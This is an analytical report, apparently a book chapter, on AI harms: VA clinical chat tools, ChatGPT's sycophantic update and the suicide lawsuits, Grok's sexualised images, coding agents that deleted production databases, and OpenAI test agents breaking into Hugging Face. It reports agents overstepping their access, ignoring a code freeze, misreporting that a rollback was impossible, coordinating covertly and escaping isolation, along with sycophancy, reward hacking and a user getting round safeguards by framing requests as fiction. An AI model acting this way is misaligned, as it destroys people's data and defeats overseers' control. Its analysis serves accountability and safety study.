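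The inspectors did not compare error rates, so this does not prove that the scribe makes fewer mistakes. But the pilot makes it hard to accept that testing and monitoring were impractical for software that drafts medical notes. A likelier explanation is that the department thought of the scribe as a medical product and the chat tools as office software. Staff then used the chat tools for medical work. One VA AI leader seems to have recognised this, telling inspectors that the tools were "not purpose-built as clinical solutions".

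### Errors the department could not count

The inspectors found a risk to patients but did not document any injury. They searched the department's safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI.

That result is weak evidence that the tools had harmed nobody. The system had no category for AI errors, and the department could not tell which records a chatbot had helped to write. If a chatbot left a drug out of a summary and the patient then received the wrong treatment, staff would probably report it as a medication error. The patient safety centre had asked in 2025 for AI to be added to the list of causes but had not received a decision. Its AI specialist had met only once with the office responsible for digital health to discuss the subject.

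The VA knew of the danger in general terms, because its bulletin of July 2023 had warned that generative AI could have a significantly negative effect on veterans' safety. This warning is weaker evidence of recklessness than Rite Aid's thousands of recorded false matches, because nobody had shown VA leaders a specific pattern of errors. The tools may save doctors enough time to justify some risk. But the leaders could not weigh that benefit against the harm without measuring the errors, and the scribe pilot shows that they knew how to start measuring them.

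After the January warning, the department gave its patient safety centre a seat on an AI oversight committee and began work on a reporting category for AI errors. In May it fully accepted two of the inspectors' three recommendations, which were to consider extending the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools and to monitor AI errors through its existing safety programmes. It accepted the third "in principle", which was to define what clinical staff may use the tools for and who oversees them. It plans to write rules on testing, monitoring and penalties for misuse, and aims to complete its work on all three recommendations by April 2027. The plan does not withdraw the tools from clinical use in the meantime.

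## ChatGPT's flattering update and Grok's image tool

The US Department of Veterans Affairs never measured how often its chat tools made mistakes. OpenAI tested an update to ChatGPT in several ways in April 2025, including a trial of whether users liked it, but it didn't measure flattery and had to withdraw the update within days. In late 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, let people on his social network X alter photographs with its chatbot Grok, and users made sexualised pictures of real people, including children. OpenAI and xAI both had signs that their products were popular while those products were doing harm.

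### How training rewarded flattery

OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from a huge body of text, then trains it on examples of good answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

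OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

Suppose a user asks whether to quit her job and put her savings into a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the older signals and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. The table shows how the combined scores change as OpenAI gives approval more weight.

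| Weight on user approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

With these invented numbers, the flattering answer scores higher than the candid one once approval carries more than 37.5 per cent of the weight. Two changes can therefore be harmless separately but harmful together. If each adds 20 percentage points to the weight on approval, the candid answer still scores higher after either one alone, but not after both.

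OpenAI thinks something similar happened with its update, which combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and outsiders cannot check it because the company did not publish the weights.

The new version did more than pay compliments. By OpenAI's own description, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions.

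### Good results and uneasy testers

Before launch, OpenAI ran the update on prepared sets of questions (offline evaluations), and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so they were poorly suited to finding harm to people who trusted the answers.

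OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model at length. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not call the problem sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI had already been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Researchers at Anthropic, a rival laboratory, had reported in 2023 that people rating chatbots' answers sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. OpenAI was also studying emotional reliance on chatbots but had not made that research part of its launch tests.

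OpenAI completed the two-day launch on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

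OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B test results look good. Those changes address the mistake it described, but almost everything known about the decision comes from OpenAI, which chose what to disclose.

### What approval ratings miss

People rate an answer when they read it, but the consequences of bad advice come later. The woman with the weak business plan may press thumbs-up in April and run out of money in December, after her rating has helped to train the model.

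Average user approval can also rise while a small group suffers. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users, those shares amount to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people, some of whom may be in both groups. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and count because they are so rare.

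A trial of 10,000 typical users would therefore include about 15 people with signs of suicidal planning. If the new version raised approval from 70 to 73 per cent, and all 15 switched from approval to disapproval, their switch would lower the approval rate by only 0.15 percentage points, a twentieth of the gain.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked the updated ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. A real patient might have given that answer a thumbs-up, and OpenAI's data would then have recorded the harm as a success. Training on such ratings is similar to, but milder than, the reward hacking seen in AI agents, because the score rises without the benefit it was supposed to measure.

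OpenAI also had a commercial reason to launch the update, because people who enjoy a chatbot come back to it and may pay for it. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users in the A/B test had been more likely to return to the new version daily. OpenAI has not said that it launched the update to increase use, but a company that judges a model partly by how often people use it will have trouble telling whether they return because it helps them or because they have come to depend on it.

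### The lawsuits over deaths

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, in Raine v. OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence.

The complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thinking, urged him to hide it from his family and helped him plan his death. It also cites OpenAI's monitoring data. According to Orlins's *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. The complaint argues that OpenAI could have ended the conversations, just as it already blocked requests for copyrighted material.

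OpenAI denies responsibility. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that a full reading of his chats showed his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to OpenAI's filing, he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. The company also said that he was under 18, lacked his parents' consent and got round its safeguards by presenting his questions as fiction. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI's argument that any harm came at least partly from his "misuse" of the product.

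Both sides' figures could be correct, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still give dangerous replies in between. The court will therefore need to look at what ChatGPT wrote after each warning sign. The misuse argument is weaker if the user was a child who behaved as distressed children often do, because a company can expect some users to be distressed. It is stronger if he had to work hard to defeat a safeguard that would have stopped most people.

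Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four over suicides and three over delusions that the plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced. Other suits concern violence. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that both estates are suing OpenAI, in separate courts. Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him.

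In January 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped 13 of the cases so they could be handled together (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). On 14 October, eight state attorneys general also sued, alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable people at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026).

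The number of suits is poor evidence that the claims are true. The eight state complaints share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), so they are closer to one accusation than eight. In another suit a man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but prosecutors had dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence.

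The main rulings so far have been about procedure. In April 2026, a federal judge ruled that the suit by Soelberg's estate could continue without waiting for the related cases in state court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports no finding that ChatGPT contributed to either death.

### What is known about causation

OpenAI launched the sycophantic update two weeks after Adam Raine's death, so the update cannot have contributed to it. His parents' case concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o. If they are right, the rollback removed the worst flattery but left a dangerous product in use, because it returned users to an earlier version.

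Deaths among ChatGPT's users do not by themselves show that it causes deaths. About nine people in 100,000 die by suicide worldwide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. If it raised the rate by 1 per cent, another 720 would die, an increase almost impossible to see in national statistics. If it helped some people to seek treatment, it might prevent a similar number of deaths. Neither 50 lawsuits nor a flat national suicide rate could therefore establish whether ChatGPT causes deaths.

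OpenAI's figures on users in crisis do not settle the question either, because they count people whose conversations show distress without measuring how many were distressed before they opened the app. A four-week experiment by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, published in March 2025, followed nearly 1,000 people and found that heavier users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may choose to use it more.

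An A/B test would give better evidence, because OpenAI decides at random who gets the new version. OpenAI could compare later signs of crisis in the two groups, although it would need very large groups to detect a rare effect and would have to stop the test if the new version seemed harmful. Only OpenAI has the data to do this for ChatGPT.

A court considers the narrower question of what caused one person's harm. In California, a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, but not that it was the only cause. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts therefore do not rule out a contribution from ChatGPT, but they make it harder to establish what would have happened without it.

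The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, say he had no history of mental illness. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they also say police identified long philosophical conversations with an AI as a contributing factor. If the police did say so, their opinion is stronger evidence than the parents' suspicion, but no court has tested it yet.

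### How people used Grok to undress strangers

According to LexisNexis, users found in late December 2025 that they could ask Grok's public account on X to alter a photograph of a real person with an instruction such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes". Grok then posted the result publicly, where the person's friends, colleagues and harassers could see it.

Requests surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. That was about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days.

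The journalists and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, each estimated how many of the images were sexualised.

| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images posted by Grok | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images analysed | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000 |
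| What they counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men and children |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | 3 million |

The journalists used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The campaign group also used AI to help sort its sample. The group found 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and applied their share of the sample to the full total.

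With a random sample of 20,000, the sampling error on the 3 million estimate is about 30,000 either way. The estimate depends far more on the group's definition, which included anyone in underwear or swimwear. The group also did not assess whether people had consented, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes. Some users will have edited pictures of themselves, so not all 3 million images were abusive. Musk had sued the group in 2023 over its research on X, so it was hardly neutral, but the journalists' separate and more cautious count still came to 1.8 million.

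The group's estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children rests on only 101 images in the sample, so the sampling error is larger and the true figure could plausibly lie between 19,000 and 28,000. The counts also depend on judging age from a picture, and some of the images may fall outside the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Even so, the sample contained dozens of images that any responsible company would want to remove at once. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 per cent of the 101 were still accessible on 15 January.

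Other websites had offered "nudifying" tools for years, but on a much smaller scale. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok produced that many sexualised pictures of women about every five hours, although pictures are easier to make than videos.

### Warnings to xAI

People had used Grok this way before. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that when X users asked Grok to remove women's clothes, it posted pictures of the women in underwear or bikinis. In August xAI added a "spicy" mode to its image and video generator, and a reporter at The Verge found that it produced topless videos of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. Consumer groups then called on American authorities to investigate. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, later said it had warned in August that the tool could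 easily be used to undress people.

The EU's Digital Services Act also required X, as a very large platform, to assess and reduce the risks its service creates. X had published three annual reports, none of which assessed Grok, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item".

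Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it was either part of X or closely enough related to it. Her article is an opinion piece that draws on her own study, and the European Commission has not yet ruled on this. But the omission is hard to defend on safety grounds, because Grok was posting pictures directly into X's public conversations.

She also cites internal documents, reported by The Washington Post, which suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year, or roughly 28 to 42 million per team member. X had its own moderators, so the team's size understates the total safety effort, but it still suggests that xAI had few people whose job was to test a new image feature for abuse.

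### What X restricted and when

On 8 January X limited image creation through Grok's account to people who paid for certain premium features. The number of images fell sharply. Payment also makes users easier to identify, which may deter some. But the British government objected that X had simply turned making unlawful images into a premium service.

About a week later, X announced that Grok's account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing. After that, the account largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. X also said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

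Musk put the responsibility on users. He warned on 3 January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He later said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had generated. That does not contradict the campaign group's estimate, which also included images of children in underwear and swimwear that his statement didn't cover.

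The restrictions on X did not at first apply to Grok's own app and website. Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that people could still generate sexual content there in private. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, says that after it contacted xAI, the company blocked the separate service from making pictures of real people in revealing clothes. That block may have come later in January or worked only in some places. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* says Reuters found Grok still making sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented.

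### The regulators' decisions

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within about two weeks of the surge, then restored access after xAI promised safeguards. The formal investigations that Britain and the EU opened in January have taken much longer.

Ofcom had still not decided by October 2026 whether X had broken the law. It had finished gathering evidence on how X assessed the risk of illegal content and handled complaints. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe X failed in its duties, it must give the company its provisional reasons and hear its reply before making a final decision. Ofcom could not investigate images made in the separate Grok service, because of gaps in how the Online Safety Act covers chatbots. Its informal pressure has achieved more so far. xAI, now SpaceXAI, has stopped British users from making or viewing pornography with Grok's image generator.

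The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December. The Commission had fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, before the surge, so that fine did not result from this investigation. The action plan that followed the fine, described in The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*, covers X's advertising records and researchers' access to its data.

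An EU ban on AI tools for making such images took effect the same week. Vergnolle doubts that a new ban will achieve much if regulators do not enforce the rules they already have. The gap in British law shows that new rules are sometimes necessary, but in the EU the Commission already had the power to demand a risk assessment of Grok on X. A ban will face the same delays if each case takes a year.

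### How the two companies' conduct compares

OpenAI knew about sycophancy in general, but its testers gave only a vague warning, which its measurements contradicted. That is closer to negligence than recklessness, because the company's main failure was that it didn't test for a hazard it had been discussing. The earlier versions at issue in the lawsuits are harder to judge. If OpenAI's systems did flag hundreds of one boy's messages, the company had specific information that a particular person was in danger, though perhaps no employee saw it.

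The warnings about Grok were more specific. Journalists had described the same kind of abuse on the same platform seven months earlier, and xAI then released an easier tool without an effective block. It also had a safer option, since the block it introduced in mid-January stopped most of the bikini requests without shutting down the image generator. The launch looks reckless unless xAI's internal records show that it tested such a safeguard and had reason to trust it. Leaving the feature open to everyone until 8 January is even harder to excuse, because the pictures were already public in the first days of the month.

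Both companies stood to gain from more use. OpenAI had evidence that users preferred the new model, and a company could honestly mistake that for evidence that the model was better. X's head of product announced on 6 January that the site had just had its highest engagement ever. He did not mention the images, and they may not have been the main reason, since major news brings people to X and American forces had seized Venezuela's president on 3 January. Even so, X had little commercial reason to hurry. Vergnolle cites a report in Le Monde that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. If they can prove it, xAI would be close to Cipolla's bandit, who gains at other people's expense.

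OpenAI began correcting its update two days after the launch finished and had removed it by about the fourth day. X took eight days after Musk's post to limit the feature to paying users, and about two weeks to block the kinds of pictures it now says it will not tolerate. If Grok made the 1.8 million sexualised images of women at a steady rate, a block after three days would have prevented about 1.2 million of them.

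OpenAI's task was easier in one respect, because it could restore the previous model without removing anything popular for long. But X's problem was easier to detect. Grok published its images under its own name, and women were replying to demand that it delete them, whereas flattery happens in private conversations and the people it harms may be grateful for it.

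## Coding agents with access to live systems

A coding agent writes software and runs commands, so it can do harm directly if its user has given it access to a live system, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only when somebody acts on it. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's database. In December 2025 part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, was down for 13 hours after an engineer used the company's Kiro agent. In April 2026 another agent deleted a small firm's database and its backups in nine seconds.

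Software teams have long had defences against such accidents. They keep the live system, known as production, separate from the copies they use for development and testing. They limit who can change production, ask a second person to approve risky changes, and store backups separately. In each of these incidents, at least one of those defences was missing.

### One database for testing and for real data

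Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app on Replit by "vibe coding", or describing the software in ordinary language and leaving the programming to an agent. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), Replit advertised itself as the safest place for vibe coding and promoted its tools to people who could not code.

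The agent had full access to Lemkin's live data because Replit used a single database for previews, testing and production, as Heise's *Artificial intelligence* explains. Lemkin hadn't realised this. He had declared a code freeze, and a project file included an instruction for the agent to change nothing without explicit permission, but no software enforced either one. When the database appeared to be empty, the agent ran a command without asking and wiped it. SaaStr counted lost records for 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

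The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but a backup existed, and the rollback worked when he tried it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, blamed the false answer on the agent's lack of access to the right internal documents, according to LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025). Heise reports that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, but SaaStr reports that he had spent 100 hours before the deletion, so the rollback probably saved much of that work.

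Replit promised Lemkin a refund and began separating development databases from production ones within days. Fortune (2025) also lists better rollback and a planning mode in which the agent cannot touch live code. The speed of the response suggests that Replit could have separated the databases earlier. He still found no way to enforce a code freeze, and the agent broke a new freeze seconds after he complained about the problem online.

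His instructions failed because a language model follows a written rule only most of the time. If an agent obeys a rule on 99.9 per cent of the occasions when it matters, the chance of at least one breach over 1,000 independent occasions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Writing the rule in capitals may make the agent obey it more often, but only taking away the agent's access removes the risk, because a permission setting blocks a forbidden command every time.

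### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how the company lost its database on 24 April 2026. He was using Cursor, a popular coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in the test environment when it found credentials that did not match.

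The agent searched for an access token, which works as a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave full access to his account at Railway, the company hosting his data. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but it used the token to delete the storage volume that held the production database. Railway's system carried out the command without requiring confirmation.

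A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions made through its API, the interface that programs use, were immediate. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts relied on the API doing what they asked. That is a reason not to require a typed confirmation, which a script cannot easily give, but a script can still finish its work if the host keeps a recoverable copy instead of destroying the data at once. Railway added the 48-hour delay to its API the same week.

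Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited, but Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, including a type restricted to one project and environment. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious. He does not mention a token that could only manage domains, which is what Crane needed. A project token might still have protected production if Crane had restricted it to the test environment.

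They also describe the backups differently. Railway kept Crane's regular backups in the same volume as the data, so he appeared to lose both, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental customers arrived to collect cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild them from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

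The host could recover the data because it also kept offsite copies in case of disasters such as a data-centre failure. Abdelwahab says the customer got all the data back, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. The lasting harm was therefore mainly lost time and disruption, much of which fell on small firms that had chosen neither the agent nor the host.

Railway had received a warning 11 days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting the wrong production volume with the same API command. A Railway employee replied that the API bypassed the 48-hour safeguard and that the deletion was permanent. The reply shows that Railway's staff knew of the hazard, but not that anyone who could change the API had read the thread. Meanwhile, Railway was encouraging customers to connect AI agents to its platform, and it promoted a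 product for doing so the day before Crane's loss.

Crane relies heavily on the agent's "confession", a message listing the safety rules it had broken. He calls this the agent "on the record", but a language model asked to explain a mistake writes a plausible explanation, which may not describe the real cause. Replit's agent also generated an apology claiming it had "panicked", and it was wrong about whether the data could be recovered. The command, the token and Railway's response to them are much better evidence of why PocketOS lost its data.

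### Amazon's reply about Kiro

Much less is public about the Amazon disruption. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. The report relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. They said engineers had let the agent fix a problem without intervening. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, the agent did so by deleting and recreating a system that customers used.

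Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools the same permissions as that person. Amazon said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". A second person would normally have had to approve the change, but nobody did.

Amazon replied in a blog post that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The disruption was limited to one region and one tool, Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. Amazon received no customer enquiries about it. The company did not explain in the post how it restored the service or whether it needed backups, but it said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to production.

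The newspaper had also reported another incident. Amazon told the newspaper that this incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", then wrote in the blog post that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the second failure was in an internal system outside AWS.

Amazon is probably right that access was a cause of the outage, but on the reported facts the agent's choice was also a cause. Narrower permissions for the engineer would have blocked Kiro's attempt to delete the system, and the excessive permissions would have caused no outage that day if Kiro had chosen a harmless repair.

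Amazon also argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a person typing commands, and that the involvement of AI was "a coincidence". People do make such mistakes. The Railway customer who lost a volume on 13 April wrote as though they had deleted it by hand. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, a far larger AWS outage in October 2025 lasted 15 hours and took ChatGPT offline, and Amazon blamed it on a bug in ordinary automation software.

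But the argument leaves out how often engineers and agents each make the mistake. Suppose engineers doing 100,000 tasks by hand would try to delete a live system five times, agents doing the same tasks would try 50 times, and 5 per cent of accounts have permissions broad enough to allow it.

| | Attempted deletions | Accounts with excessive permissions | Expected outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers by hand | 5 | 5% | 0.25 |
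| Agents | 50 | 5% | 2.5 |
| Agents, after an audit of permissions | 50 | 0.5% | 0.25 |

With these invented rates, the company could prevent nine in ten of the agents' outages either by making agents as careful as its engineers or by correcting the permissions. It can correct permissions without waiting for a better model, so Amazon's emphasis on access makes practical sense, but access is an incomplete explanation of the cause. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it sells Kiro and has not published the rates others would need to check this.

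### Targets for using AI at work

Amazon reportedly wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Other employers have put more pressure on staff. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that Shopify made using AI effectively "a fundamental expectation" of every employee and that Coinbase fired engineers who did not adopt AI tools.

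Such a target could lead to an incident if, for example, an engineer short of her quota gave an agent a delicate repair she would otherwise have done herself, or if managers started to see a second person's approval as a delay. No public evidence so far shows that either happened at Amazon. An engineer can meet a weekly target without giving an agent access to production, for instance by asking for help with a test script. Lemkin and Crane ran their own companies, so no employer was setting them a quota when their agents deleted their data. Lemkin was simply enthusiastic. The day before he reported the deletion, he called Replit "the most addictive app" he had ever used.

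Connecting targets with incidents would require messages showing why an engineer used the agent, or incident rates from similar teams with and without a target. He et al. had unusually good data on a company with a target, but measured its output and code reviews, not its outages.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company, unnamed in the study, told staff to use AI to double their productivity within 12 months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Its figure for the rise in output is based on the 564 developers who were active for at least three months.

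| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in a typical pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output reached 2.09 times its baseline, but only in the tenth month. Little changed on the day of the announcement. Each developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given month, He and colleagues put the gain from AI at 1.46 times. Even that figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. The company also had many new projects and no limits on AI spending, so other firms should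 expect smaller gains.

Pull requests got larger, and those adding new features grew slightly faster than pull requests as a whole. This is evidence against the suspicion that developers met the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which cancel an earlier change, fell slightly. This is evidence against the prediction that heavy use of AI would quickly fill the code with faults so obvious that colleagues had to undo them. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, but the share of pull requests that nobody merged rose from 9 to 15 per cent. Even a steady merge rate would mean little if reviewers had become easier to satisfy.

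Reviewers had less time for each pull request, because the company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while its pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each handled about twice as many. They do not seem to have neglected AI-written code in particular, since it was as likely to get a human review as other code by the same author in the same month. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides similar evidence from 224 organisations. Pull requests with traces of AI were less likely to have a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. Part of the difference may therefore come from a few prolific people whose work gets little review whichever tools they use.

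### What revert rates cannot detect

A team reverts a change only after somebody notices a fault and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. The number of reverts therefore doesn't reflect undiscovered security holes, or code that works today but that no employee understands well enough to repair next year. As people read less of the code, they may also miss faults that would once have led them to revert a change.

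Teams often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the original one. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, but He et al. could not tell whether these fixes addressed old faults or new ones introduced by AI. One mildly encouraging result is that, in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same project.

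The revert rate can also fall while the number of reverts rises. By the study's estimate, reverts per developer rose by 40 per cent and all pull requests by 80 per cent, so the rate fell by about a fifth. The harm to customers depends on the number of faulty changes.

Severe incidents are rarer still, and one ruinous change among 10,000 would barely affect the rate. The deletions at Replit and PocketOS would not have counted, because both agents sent commands directly to a live system without a pull request. To find out whether its agents were causing such losses, a company would have to record every outage and deletion, along with who or what ran the command and which permissions allowed it.

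## OpenAI's test agents and the Hugging Face break-in

The agents that deleted data at Replit and PocketOS already had a way into the live systems they damaged. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left an environment designed to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected its agents with it on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

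The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for several of its internal systems, and copied some private data and code. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of this activity. A laboratory would normally regard such a test as part of development, but this one became a deployment once the agents could affect another company's live systems.

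### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report describe what staff saw and did. During training in May, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software. This improvised message board later helped hundreds of agents coordinate the break-in.

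| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not learn what this meant |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
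| 5 July | The service had crashed, and responders found unauthorised administrator-level changes in it | They took it offline, fixed the flaws they knew of and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | No new warning | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in the same service | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
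| 20 July | Stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |
| 21 July | No new warning | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's responders had traced an alert to agents using that board. At least two groups of employees had therefore seen the board before 5 July, but what they knew did not reach the people who needed it. The failure is closer to NASA's before the Challenger launch, when different parts of the organisation held different pieces of knowledge, than to Robodebt, where officials removed a legal warning from a brief after reading it. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI hid a warning.

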